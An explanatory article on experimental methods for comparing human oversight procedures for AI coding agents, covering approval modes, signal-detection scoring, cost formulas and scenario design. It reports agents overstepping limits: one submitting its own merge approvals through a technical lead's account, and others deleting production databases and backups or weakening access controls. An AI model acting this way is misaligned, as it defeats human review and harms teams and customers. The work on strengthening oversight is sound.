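# Experimental methods for evaluating human oversight procedures for AI coding agents

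## How people oversee coding agents, and what an experiment compares

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work largely on its own. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and hands over a finished change. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes this process as a loop in which the model proposes an action, a surrounding program (the harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until it submits the work or the run ends. People check agents' work because agents make errors and sometimes take actions the task did not authorise, which is known as overreach. An oversight procedure specifies who does the checking, when, with what information and with what power to stop the agent.

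Experimenters compare oversight procedures to find out which works better. They give reviewers scenarios, each a single piece of agent work such as a command or a code change, and the reviewers must approve or block each one. Either different reviewers use different procedures or each reviewer uses several, and the experimenters compare the decisions made under each procedure.

### One task, from request to merge

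*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) demonstrates a coding agent of the same name on a small web service for managing tasks. One job in the tests was to add an address that returns a summary of the tasks. A person can intervene at six points in a job like this. The early steps below follow the demonstration, and the later ones are ordinary practice.

1. Before the request, the developer sets limits. In the demonstration one rule forbids any write to the production configuration folder, and the harness enforces it whatever the model proposes. Another rule, to reuse existing validation code, only goes into the model's instructions, so it depends on the model following it.
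2. The agent requests access to three files, and the developer grants or refuses it.
3. Before any edit, the agent presents two ways of writing the function behind the new address. One matches the existing code and the other is simpler but breaks its conventions. The developer picks the one that matches.
4. The agent edits files, runs the tests and revises. The developer can approve each edit or command before it runs, or watch the log and interrupt.
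5. The agent submits the finished change, often as a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to the shared codebase. A person reads the diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new code) and approves it, rejects it or sends it back.
6. Someone merges the change into the shared codebase. The team can still reverse it later, but not whatever the code did in the meantime.

An approval can be recorded at the fifth step without a person having reviewed the change. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that had begun requiring someone other than the author to review every merge. In 71 of the 263 merges after the requirement began, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

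### What developers do in practice

The best description of everyday oversight so far is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and sorted their oversight work into four forms.

Control in advance covers everything a developer configures before delegating a task, including permissions, lists of things the agent must never delete, and a file of standing instructions about the project. Practices varied a lot among participants. One called the instruction file his most important asset, while another just used the default mode. Next, in joint planning, the developer and agent draft a plan together. The developer splits the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes writes the central few lines of code to settle the approach.

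Live monitoring means following the agent's log or stated reasoning as it works, and pausing it when something looks wrong. Review afterwards means reading the diff, running tests, perhaps having a second model judge the result, and sending faulty work back. Two participants pointed out that each repair restarts the review, because the agent may have changed other things while making it.

Participants discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They rarely monitored the agent live, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that task size is the reason, because participants working on production software mostly delegated tasks that an agent finished within about a minute, which left little to monitor. The finding may therefore not apply to agents that run for hours. Dhanorkar and colleagues also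 acknowledge that 12 of the 17 participants worked at their own company, and that the division into before, during and after partly mirrors the order of the interview questions. The division is still useful to experimenters as a list of points where an oversight procedure can act.

Participants in the interviews also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent where they did not know the language or library. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that attention varies with risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved some type of agent action without close review. Even when a procedure requires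 a person to review every change, that person may only glance at the test results, so experimenters need to record what reviewers do as well as which procedure they were given.

### The procedures under comparison

Interviews can't show which form of oversight catches more bad work, so experimenters turn the general forms into specific procedures. Five procedures come up repeatedly.

When every action requires approval, the agent pauses before each step and a person allows or denies it. The person sees every action before it runs, but has to answer many prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic name approval fatigue as a core weakness, meaning that people get used to the prompts and approve without scrutiny. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a milder version for agents that operate a computer's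 screen and keyboard, in which the agent pauses only before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

In automated review with escalation, a second model checks the agent's actions, lets some run, and refers the rest to a person for a decision. The person gets fewer prompts but cannot catch an action that the model wrongly allowed.

With standing rules, the user decides by category before the agent starts, marking each kind of action "allow", "ask" or "never". For instance, the user might allow edits in the test folder and forbid deletions. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so someone who marks every category "ask" must still approve actions one at a time.

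With plan approval, the agent writes out its intended steps and begins only when a person agrees. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* examines a related but stricter procedure that uses a chain of documents, where each stage starts only if the user invokes it and the previous document has the required status. The weakness is that the agent can depart from the approved plan during execution.

Reviewing only the finished change causes the fewest interruptions, because the agent works undisturbed and the reviewer makes the whole decision at the end. But the review comes too late to stop actions with effects outside the code, such as a command that erases a database.

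Commercial tools mix these procedures. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, both combine standing rules with other controls (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), so reporting that reviewers "used Claude Code" doesn't identify which procedure they used. Hedwig scores each proposed action, then runs it silently, runs it and flags it for later inspection, or stops for approval.

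### Testing the agent, the reviewer or the procedure

Many studies with "oversight" in the title do not compare oversight procedures. Readers can identify these studies by checking what the experimenters varied.

Shukla and colleagues gave two coding agents, Hedwig and Claude Code, the same two programming tasks, with 11 write operations between them, and supplied the preferences of an invented cautious developer. A language model judge marked four of the operations as needing a human check. Hedwig paused at all four and at two others the judge had not marked, while Claude Code paused at two of the four. No human reviewer made any decisions, so the test measures how well the agents' pauses matched the judge's labels, but not whether a person would then decide correctly.

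In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the reviewer. They had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that the available checks did not reveal (a silent defect). Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. This helps show which errors people miss, but because the procedure stayed the same throughout, the result cannot show whether a different one, such as plan approval, would have caught more.

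To test a procedure, experimenters keep the agent's work and the pool of reviewers the same and vary the rule reviewers use to decide. Such studies are less common, and some of the most informative concern agents that browse the web or run everyday errands. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* that earlier work had mostly examined oversight mechanisms as isolated interface features, which made broader strategies hard to compare.

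### The controlled comparison

A controlled comparison gives reviewers the same scenarios but randomly assigns them to different oversight procedures. Random assignment helps separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of who uses it. Developers who choose to approve every command probably differ from those who choose to read only the final diff. The first group may be more cautious, less busy, or new to the project. If they also make fewer errors, nobody can tell whether the procedure is the reason. With random assignment, any difference in caution or experience between the groups is due to chance, and the analyst can estimate how large such differences tend to be.

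To score reviewers' decisions, experimenters need a reference answer for each scenario, which is the decision that counts as correct. They set it before any reviewer sees the scenario, and they have to state the standard that makes it correct. Yan tested three permission procedures on everyday tasks with people from outside the software industry, and distinguished two standards: whether the assigned task required the action, and whether the participant wanted the agent to take it without asking. Booking a requested ride to the airport meets the first standard, but a participant may still want the agent to ask first. Approving work that should have been blocked under the reference answer is a miss, and refusing acceptable work is a false block.

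Plan approval makes it difficult to give every reviewer the same scenarios. With a fixed script, every reviewer sees identical actions, but a reviewer who improves the plan cannot change what the agent does next. If the agent is live, the improved plan takes effect, but reviewers then face different actions and share only the starting tasks. Chen and colleagues compared four strategies live on the web with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. A fixed script could not have shown the drop in problematic actions.

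The experimenters must also decide how many procedures each person uses. Let Y(A) and Y(B) be the same reviewer's scores under procedures A and B. The effect of using A rather than B on that reviewer is Y(A) − Y(B), and the experimenters want to estimate the average of this difference over all reviewers. In a between-group design, such as Yan's trial, each reviewer uses only one procedure, so the experimenters never see both scores for anyone. They instead subtract one group's mean from the other's and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. In a within-reviewer design, everyone uses every procedure and the experimenters subtract the scores person by person. Differences in reviewers' general skill or care largely cancel out because they affect both scores in the same direction. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 48 people, who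 supervised agents on general, non-coding tasks both with confirmation at intermediate points and with confirmation only at the end.

Within-reviewer designs need fewer people, but they risk carry-over, the effect of an earlier condition or scenario on how a reviewer handles a later one. A reviewer who has just found a planted error under procedure A will read more suspiciously under procedure B. These designs still use randomization, but to set the order of conditions or scenarios.

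### Why a procedure has to be judged whole

The five procedures differ in what the reviewer sees, when the decision falls, what the reviewer can do, and what happens by default:

| Procedure | Information | Timing | Authority | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | One proposed edit or command | Before each action | Allow or deny | The agent waits |
| Automated review with escalation | Only the escalated actions | Before each escalated action | Allow or deny | Cleared actions run, escalated ones wait |
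| Standing rules | Categories, no particular case | Before the run, and again under "ask" | Allow, forbid or postpone a category | Uncovered actions run or wait, depending on the tool |
| Plan approval | Intended steps, usually no code yet | Before the first edit | Approve, amend or reject the plan | The agent does not start |
| Review of the finished change | The diff and test results | After the work | Approve, reject or send back | The change stays unmerged, but past commands keep their effects |

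These parts depend on one another. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that people can intervene meaningfully only when they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small problems grow. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly holds that oversight during a run needs a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that responds to risk, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. A reviewer gets little help from a well-timed prompt that shows only an unreadable command, or from a clear explanation that arrives after the command has run. For a team deciding what to adopt, a fair test therefore compares complete procedures.

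A test that compares complete designs can't show which difference between them caused the result. Suppose reviewers who approve a plan written in plain language miss fewer errors than reviewers who approve raw commands one by one. The two groups differ both in when they decide and in what information they see. The plain language alone may have caused the improvement, in which case a team could keep approving each command and add a readable description. Yan's conditions differed in both the timing and the scope of decisions, so Yan claims to compare complete designs, not to isolate the effect of letting users write the rules.

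Experimenters can find out which part of an oversight procedure matters by testing the parts in different combinations. For example, two kinds of information (raw command or plain description) and two timings (each action, or batches of ten) make four conditions. Comparing them shows what each change contributes and whether one works only alongside the other. Each added part with two settings doubles the number of conditions, which in a between-group design halves the number of reviewers in each. Some combinations are impossible. A reviewer who decides at the planning stage cannot inspect the exact command, because the agent has not written it yet.

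## Measuring decision quality, cost and time

Every review decision has one of four outcomes: a correct block of bad work, a correct approval of good work, a miss (bad work approved) or a false block (good work blocked). "Bad" means only that the reference answer for the scenario is to block the work. Sending a change back for repair counts as a block, since the change does not go ahead as it stands.

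Two rates summarise these outcomes. H is the share of bad work that a procedure blocks, and F is the share of good work it blocks. Both rates must cover everything the agent did, including actions no person saw. Suppose a second model escalates 90% of bad actions to a reviewer, who blocks 70% of those. The reviewer's own rate is 0.70, but the procedure's H is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because the 10% of bad actions that were not escalated ran without review.

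### Why one percentage misleads

The approval rate is easy to collect but is a poor measure of decision quality. If 400 of 1,000 scenarios are bad, a perfect reviewer approves the 600 good ones. A reviewer who ignores the code and approves 60% at random also approves about 600, but about 240 of those are bad.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference answer, would distinguish between those two reviewers but has a different fault. Consider two invented procedures. Procedure A has H = 0.60 and F = 0.06, so its reviewers rarely stop good work but let 40% of bad work through. Procedure B has H = 0.80 and F = 0.25. The table shows the results for 10,000 scenarios, first when 40% are bad and then when 1% are bad.

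| | A, 40% bad | B, 40% bad | A, 1% bad | B, 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 2,400 | 3,200 | 60 | 80 |
| Misses | 1,600 | 800 | 40 | 20 |
| False blocks | 360 | 1,500 | 594 | 2,475 |
| Correct approvals | 5,640 | 4,500 | 9,306 | 7,425 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 94% | 75% |

A is more accurate in both cases, although it misses twice as much bad work. Accuracy counts a miss and a false block equally, so when bad work is rare, the score depends almost entirely on false blocks. With 1% bad work, a reviewer who approved everything would be 99% accurate and beat both procedures.

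H alone has the opposite weakness, because a reviewer can raise it to 1 by blocking everything. Yan therefore reported two separate scores, the share of overreach blocked and the share of required actions completed (1 − F in the notation here).

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory offers a way to interpret H and F together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and they divide detection into sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from acceptable output, and response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the evidence they think they see. They count unfair outputs as errors too, and note that scoring the detection of unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness.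 Scoring the detection of overreach similarly requires deciding what the task authorised.

The theory assumes that each scenario arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad work arouses more than good work on average, but the two overlap, because some silent defects look harmless and some correct code looks odd. The reviewer blocks whenever suspicion passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad work and also stops more good work. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

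d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that bad work arouses and the average for good work. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell bad work from good. The second measure, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards blocking.

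For procedure A, z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.06) = −1.555, which gives d′ = 1.81 and c = 0.65. For procedure B, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.25) = −0.674, which gives d′ = 1.52 and c = −0.08. A's reviewers are somewhat better at telling bad work from good, but they miss more bad work because they need stronger evidence before they block. If the model holds and they lowered their threshold until they blocked 25% of good work, as B's reviewers do, they would catch 87% of bad work, compared with B's 80%.

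Reviewers with a low d′ need clearer information or more expertise, but different instructions may be enough if their threshold is in the wrong place. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones. However, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that people in detection experiments do not easily adapt their threshold to the stated payoffs. A team that rewords A's instructions should therefore test the result as a new procedure and not assume the 87%.

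### Extreme rates and unequal spread

Small experiments often include a reviewer who blocks every bad scenario. That reviewer's block rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of blocks and 1 to the number of scenarios before dividing, separately for bad and good work. Seven blocks out of seven become 7.5 out of 8, or 0.94. Advocates of the correction recommend applying it to every reviewer, including those without extreme rates.

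The correction matters when reading *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which applied these measures to language models acting as overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or violated exactly one. The experimenters kept each recommendation and the customer reviews behind it fixed, and varied the accompanying account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation, from no account to a detailed list of checks it claimed to have made. When the reviews were not labelled by restaurant, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the detailed one. H stayed at about 1 while F rose from 0.39 to 0.60, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the models had become worse at spotting errors, but they still caught nearly all of them and instead flagged more of the correct recommendations.

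The experiment included no human overseers, so it doesn't directly measure how people respond to such accounts. Its d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, but the correction largely determined the second figure because the models blocked every flawed recommendation in the detailed condition. That condition included about 285 judgements of flawed work. With 20 such judgements, the same perfect record and the same F would have given a d′ of about 1.7. When reviewers catch every error, an experiment needs harder scenarios to show how much better one procedure is at revealing errors.

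Another assumption behind d′ is that suspicion varies as much for good work as for bad. Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect for some tasks. Code review may well be one of them, since bad changes range from those that break the build immediately to those with a flaw that no test covers. If the variation differs, d′ changes with the threshold and no longer measures only the ability to tell good work from bad.

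Experimenters can detect the problem from ratings, but not from approve-or-block decisions. They ask the reviewer to rate each scenario from 1 (certainly acceptable) to 6 (certainly to be blocked). Treating only a 6 as a block gives one pair of H and F, treating 5 and 6 as blocks gives another, and so on through five pairs. Plotting H against F traces a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a reviewer shown one bad and one good scenario together would pick out the bad one. An area of 0.5 means the reviewer is guessing, and 1 is perfect. Plotting z(H) against z(F) instead should give a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. Experimenters use the ratings only to rank scenarios by suspicion, because a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have detected a defect.

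### What the errors cost

A team choosing between A and B needs to know how often its agent produces bad work and how much each kind of mistake hurts. The expected cost of one scenario combines them:

expected cost = p(1 − H) · C_miss + (1 − p)F · C_block + cost of review time

Here p is the base rate, the share of scenarios that should be blocked. C_miss is the cost of one miss, and C_block is the cost of one false block. A scenario should be blocked with probability p, and such a scenario is missed with probability 1 − H, so the first term is the average loss from misses. The second term is the average loss from false blocks.

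Lynn and colleagues give a fuller formula that also assigns values to correct decisions. The short formula ranks procedures in the same order if they all face the same base rate, C_miss is the value of a correct block minus the value of a miss, and C_block is the value of a correct approval minus the value of a false block. The value that a perfect reviewer would obtain is then the same under every procedure, so it does not affect the comparison.

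The invented example assigns a loss of 1 unit to each false block and leaves out review time for now. The last column is B's extra false blocks divided by its extra catches.

| Base rate p | C_miss | Cost under A | Cost under B | Extra false blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 3.24 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 94 |

In the first row, bad work is common. Over 10,000 scenarios, B catches 800 more bad ones than A but wrongly blocks 1,140 more good ones, or about 1.4 extra false blocks for each extra catch. B is the better choice because one miss counts as much as 20 false blocks.

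In the second row the reviewers behave as before, but bad work is rare. B catches only 20 more bad scenarios than A and wrongly stops 1,881 more good ones, which is about 94 false blocks per extra catch. A miss counts as only 20 false blocks, so A now has the lower total loss. In the third row the ratio is the same, but a miss counts as 200 false blocks, so B has the lower total loss again.

The formula can also be applied to two procedures that need no reviewer. For approving every change, it gives p · C_miss, which is 0.20 in the second row. That is lower than the result for B, so a team in that position would do better with no review than with B. For blocking every change, it gives (1 − p) · C_block, which is 0.60 in the first row and lower than the results for both A and B. Few teams would accept that conclusion, because C_block does not stay at 1 when every change is refused. One delayed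 change is a nuisance, but an agent is worthless if none of its work is ever merged. The formula is therefore safest for comparing procedures whose false-block rates a team could tolerate.

The example also changes p while holding H and F fixed, but with real reviewers H and F may change with p. Experimenters usually include far more bad work than an agent produces in daily use, to get enough decisions about it. In Yan's trial, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. Reviewers who find problems that often have good reason to block readily, but they might relax when only one action in a hundred is bad. Putting an everyday base rate into the formula corrects for how often each error can arise, but not for any shift in the reviewers' threshold for blocking.

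### Time and money

The last term of the formula can also change the ranking. In the third row, B leads by 0.21 units per scenario. If a false block takes ten minutes of a developer's time, that lead equals about two minutes, so B loses it if its reviewers need more than two extra minutes per scenario.

Many studies report the number of prompts a person had to answer, because software logs it automatically. This count is a weak measure of effort, since permission to rename a file and approval of a plan for a week of database changes each count as one prompt. In Yan's trial, standing rules led to fewer prompts than approval of every action but did not reliably reduce total time. Effort per item also varies with what the person sees. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when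 an AI system's prediction was confident. Adding a model's verdict to each prompt may therefore change the time people spend on it, and multiplying the number of prompts by a fixed number of seconds would hide that change.

Intervention time is the better measure because it covers all the time a person spends on oversight. It has four components, which need to be recorded separately.

Active reading time is the time a reviewer spends examining a scenario and deciding. Experimenters can log when the scenario is on screen and in use, but they can't tell from the log whether the reviewer was thinking carefully or distracted. A very short time doesn't prove that the reviewer was efficient, since they may have approved the scenario without reading it.

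Waiting time is harder to assign, because either side can be waiting. When the agent pauses for an answer, the job finishes later but nobody is working. When the reviewer waits for the agent, the time counts as effort only if they cannot use it for something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that mostly browsed the web. Delays were a major complaint, and several participants wanted to leave the agent running and return to it later. One of them, however, found it hard to catch up after missing a point. A fair record therefore gives the elapsed time from request to finished work separately from the person's working time, and counts time spent catching up as work.

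Rule setup is the time spent writing permissions and instructions before the agent starts. The user spends this time once but saves time on each action, so the measured benefit depends on the length of the experiment. If setup takes ten minutes and saves 15 seconds per action, the user breaks even after 40 actions. The rules would therefore lose time in an 18-action session but might save time over a month of use, unless the user has to keep revising them.

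Repair is the time spent correcting a wrong decision and its effects. After a false block, someone must explain or overturn the refusal, and after a miss, someone must find the fault, reverse it and clean up. Repair counts as intervention time, but if C_miss and C_block already include it, the analyst must leave it out of the formula's last term to avoid counting it twice.

Compute cost is the amount charged for running models. If a procedure uses a second model, each action that model checks adds to the cost, as does any work the agent has to redo. To combine compute with the other costs, the analyst converts the person's time into money. For example, at a hypothetical wage of $90 an hour, 40 seconds of reading costs $1. Teams with different wages and model prices can recalculate the total if the experimenters also publish the minutes spent and the model usage.

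Studies need to report time and decision quality together. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested a redesigned display of the agent's work with another 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but the effect on accuracy was small (0.18), and the researchers did not consider it meaningful. If accuracy was unchanged, the display is an improvement. But 12 people are too few to rule out that it made decisions somewhat worse, and a modest increase in missed errors could easily outweigh the time saved.

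### Scoring the decision apart from its consequences

Much of what happens to a change after approval has nothing to do with the review, so it is a poor basis for judging the reviewer. A missed defect may do no damage because a later test catches it, and a sound change may fail because another team altered the code it relied on. An oversight experiment therefore uses the reference answer to determine whether a decision was a miss, and counts the consequences of the miss separately in C_miss. Lynn and colleagues make the same distinction, defining a miss as an event and its payoff as a separate quantity.

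Later events also give a biased record of reviewers' mistakes. When reviewers approve bad work, the fault may eventually surface, but when they block good work, nobody learns that it would have been fine because the change never goes in. A team that judged its reviewers by incidents alone would therefore push them towards blocking more.

After a reviewer blocks a change, the outcome depends heavily on the agent. Two reviewers may both be right to reject a change, one with a precise comment and the other with none. The agent might fix the fault in the first case and introduce a new one in the second. The reviewers would then score equally on their decisions, but the first would score much better on the final code. Both scores are useful, but the final-code score measures the reviewer, the comment and the agent's repair together.

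A reviewer can also block a flawed change by accident, for example by rejecting it for clumsy variable names without noticing that it skips a permission check. If the agent then fixes the names and resubmits the change, the reviewer may approve it with the flaw still there. Experimenters can detect accidental blocks by asking for a reason with each one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues asked their model overseers for reasons, and in 98% of the correct rejections the overseers identified the criterion actually violated.

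The eventual consequences still matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and separates monitoring a system from intervening in it. A reviewer might correctly recognise that a command will erase a database but press "deny" only after it has run. Recording both the decision and the damage shows that the prompt came too late, whereas the decision alone would make the procedure look sound and the damage alone would make the reviewer look careless.

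If a procedure changes what the agent does, the analyst has to use a separate base rate, p, for each procedure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies. This drop lowers p but would not appear in H or F, so using the same p for every procedure would hide it.

### Errors that nobody can price

The formula requires a value for C_miss, but no credible value exists for the worst errors. Developers can estimate the hours lost to a broken build, but they have much less evidence for estimating the harm from leaked medical records or a backdoor in a widely used library. Such events are rare, so there are few past cases to average, and one extreme case can outweigh all the others. Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company that chose the procedure. Critics can fairly say that any figure entered for C_miss is a guess, and that reporting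 the result with decimals makes it look like a measurement.

One reply is to give up the single price and report the result over a range. Lynn and colleagues do something similar for a cost that varies, by calculating expected value at its highest and lowest levels and drawing the band between them. For two procedures there is an even simpler summary, the ratio of costs at which they tie. Leaving review time aside, it is

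C_miss / C_block = [(1 − p) / p] × [(F_B − F_A) / (H_B − H_A)]

In the invented example, the second bracket is 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95. The procedures are equally good when a miss is about 8.6 times as bad as a false block at a base rate of 0.1, 94 times as bad at 0.01, and 949 times as bad at 0.001. These ratios equal the extra false blocks per extra catch calculated earlier. At a base rate of 0.01, people can choose between the procedures without putting a figure on the harm from a leak of medical records. They need only judge whether the leak is worse than 94 unnecessary refusals, which most would do immediately.

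Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculated a break-even point of this kind from their restaurant data. Adding the detailed account cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%, so it was worthwhile only if a miss was at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. Their calculation assumed that half of all recommendations were flawed. If 1% were flawed and the rates stayed the same, the break-even ratio would be nearly 1,500, so a published ratio means little without the share of flawed recommendations it assumes.

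Reporting a range does not settle the choice between two procedures if reasonable estimates of the ratio may run from 50 to 5,000 and the tie falls in the middle. The base rate of severe errors may be as uncertain as their cost. The tie is also unstable when the two procedures catch nearly the same share of bad work, because the formula divides by the difference between those shares. Some organisations will not accept a catastrophic error in exchange for any number of saved minutes. They can first set a limit, such as a maximum miss rate for actions that could destroy customer data, and then compare costs only among the procedures that meet it.

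Both approaches need H for severe errors specifically. If one bad scenario in eight is severe, a procedure that blocks 90% of minor errors and 10% of severe ones has an overall H of 0.80. Multiplying the overall miss rate of 0.20 by the cost of a severe error would badly understate the expected cost of each severe error, because the procedure misses 90% of them. The analyst instead calculates the miss term separately for each consequence level, with its own base rate, H and C_miss, and adds the results.

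## Choosing scenarios across consequence levels

Experimenters need scenarios at several consequence levels to measure misses separately for minor and severe errors. A scenario's consequence level is the amount of harm a wrong approval would do, and experimenters set it before the study starts. If they set it after seeing the decisions, they could too easily classify an embarrassing miss as minor.

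### Defining consequence

The harm from a wrong approval depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action and how much effort or money that would take, whether it affects people or systems outside the user's own environment, and whether it exposes or alters sensitive data, such as passwords or customer records.

Yan built consequence categories from existing tools, collecting 538 from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, a sample chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They recorded what each tool can do (such as read, delete, send or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's environment. Agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for the other two dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0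 is chance, which suggests that people can apply such labels consistently even when the sample includes hard cases.

The scheme needs some changes to suit coding agents. It has no separate dimension for reversibility. In Yan's trial, moving a promotional email to the trash and permanently deleting an old timesheet both counted as "delete", though the user could recover only the email. The labellers also saw only each tool's name, description and input format, so their labels describe what the tool can do rather than what a particular call does. This works badly for coding agents because the same command-line tool can list a folder or wipe a disk. Experimenters should therefore label the whole scenario, meaning the exact command or change and where it takes effect.

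### Three levels of coding work

Applied to coding, the three questions give a scale like this one:

| Level | Typical scenario | Undoing it | Reach | Data at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An edit on the developer's own branch | Seconds | The developer's copy | None |
| Medium | A new dependency or a change to the build | Hours, including a check of every machine that installed it | Teammates and build servers | Possibly build passwords |
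| High | Deletion of production data | Only from a backup, if one survives | Customers | Customer records |

Many scenarios do not fit into a single row. An agent that copies a production password into a public log has changed one line, which anyone can remove, but someone may already have read the password. A workable rule is to set the level by the worst of the three answers, because averaging them would let two harmless answers offset a catastrophic one.

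A command's consequence level also depends on safeguards that aren't visible in the command. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's report from the company PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the production database and the backups stored alongside it. A labeller who assumed the backups would survive would have rated the command's consequence level too low. Each scenario therefore needs a short note on what backups exist and where.

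Real incidents are a good source of high-consequence scenarios. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt several as tests, along with matched harmless versions. The incidents included the deletion of data on the Replit platform during a code freeze, and a command that tore down cloud infrastructure using an out-of-date record of what existed. Two commercial coding agents were run unattended on ten of the rebuilt incidents. Both agents repeated one incident, a deletion involving placeholder files, every time. In 27 sessions on the other nine, neither agent did any harm. Experimenters therefore can't count on a live agent to produce a disaster while a reviewer is watching, and will usually have to script high-consequence scenarios or replay recordings.

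### Consequence, correctness and difficulty

Each consequence level needs both acceptable and unacceptable work. Otherwise reviewers can score well just by reacting to how dangerous a scenario looks. In Yan's set of 18 actions, both actions that read private data were overreach, and the task required all five actions outside the consequence categories. Someone who denied every private-data request and allowed every uncategorised action would have got seven of the 18 right without considering the task. The other eleven actions involved spending, sending or deleting, and each of those categories contained both required actions and overreach.

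Developers sometimes ask agents to do dangerous things, such as deleting a retired production table, and an agent may delete only that table after checking the backup. Without such scenarios, experimenters would not notice if a procedure made reviewers refuse anything containing the word "production".

The reference answer for a run has to account for everything the agent did while completing the task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which the agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the resulting code. A reference answer based on the diff alone would therefore accept a run that fixed the bug but left a private folder open to everyone. The correct answer is to block that run, and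 if a procedure shows reviewers only the diff, it is fair to count their misses against the procedure.

How hard an error is to detect is also separate from how severe it is. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a guide to spotting potential harms before building an AI product, plots how easily people can detect an error against how much effort it takes to repair. An error can be obvious and disastrous, such as a command that drops the customer table, or subtle and trivial, such as a rounding error in a debug message. If the severe errors in an experiment are also the subtle ones, a high miss rate for them may show only that they were hard to see.

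The cleanest way to separate the effect of the stakes from the difficulty of finding a flaw is to place the same flaw at different consequence levels. Suppose a cleanup script empties whichever folder is named in a setting, without checking whether the setting is blank. The low-consequence version clears temporary files on a laptop, while the high-consequence version clears customer uploads from production storage. Finding the flaw takes the same reading in both, so a difference in how often reviewers miss it reflects how they respond to the stakes.

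### A set of 36 scenarios

Three consequence levels and two kinds of work give six combinations, and six scenarios for each combination make 36 in total. The table gives one invented example for each combination.

| Level | Acceptable (6 per level) | Unacceptable (6 per level) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Renames a function and updates every call to it | Rewrites a date filter so that it drops the last day of each month |
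| Medium | Updates a testing library to the version the team chose | Installs a package whose name is one letter off the intended one |
| High | Deletes the retired table named in the task, after checking the backup | Deletes a live table because an old file lists it as retired |

With only one scenario per cell, a result could depend on a quirk of that scenario. Six scenarios per cell allow two easy, two moderate and two hard ones. The set then splits into two halves of 18, each with one scenario of every difficulty from every cell, so a reviewer who uses two procedures can use a different half for each.

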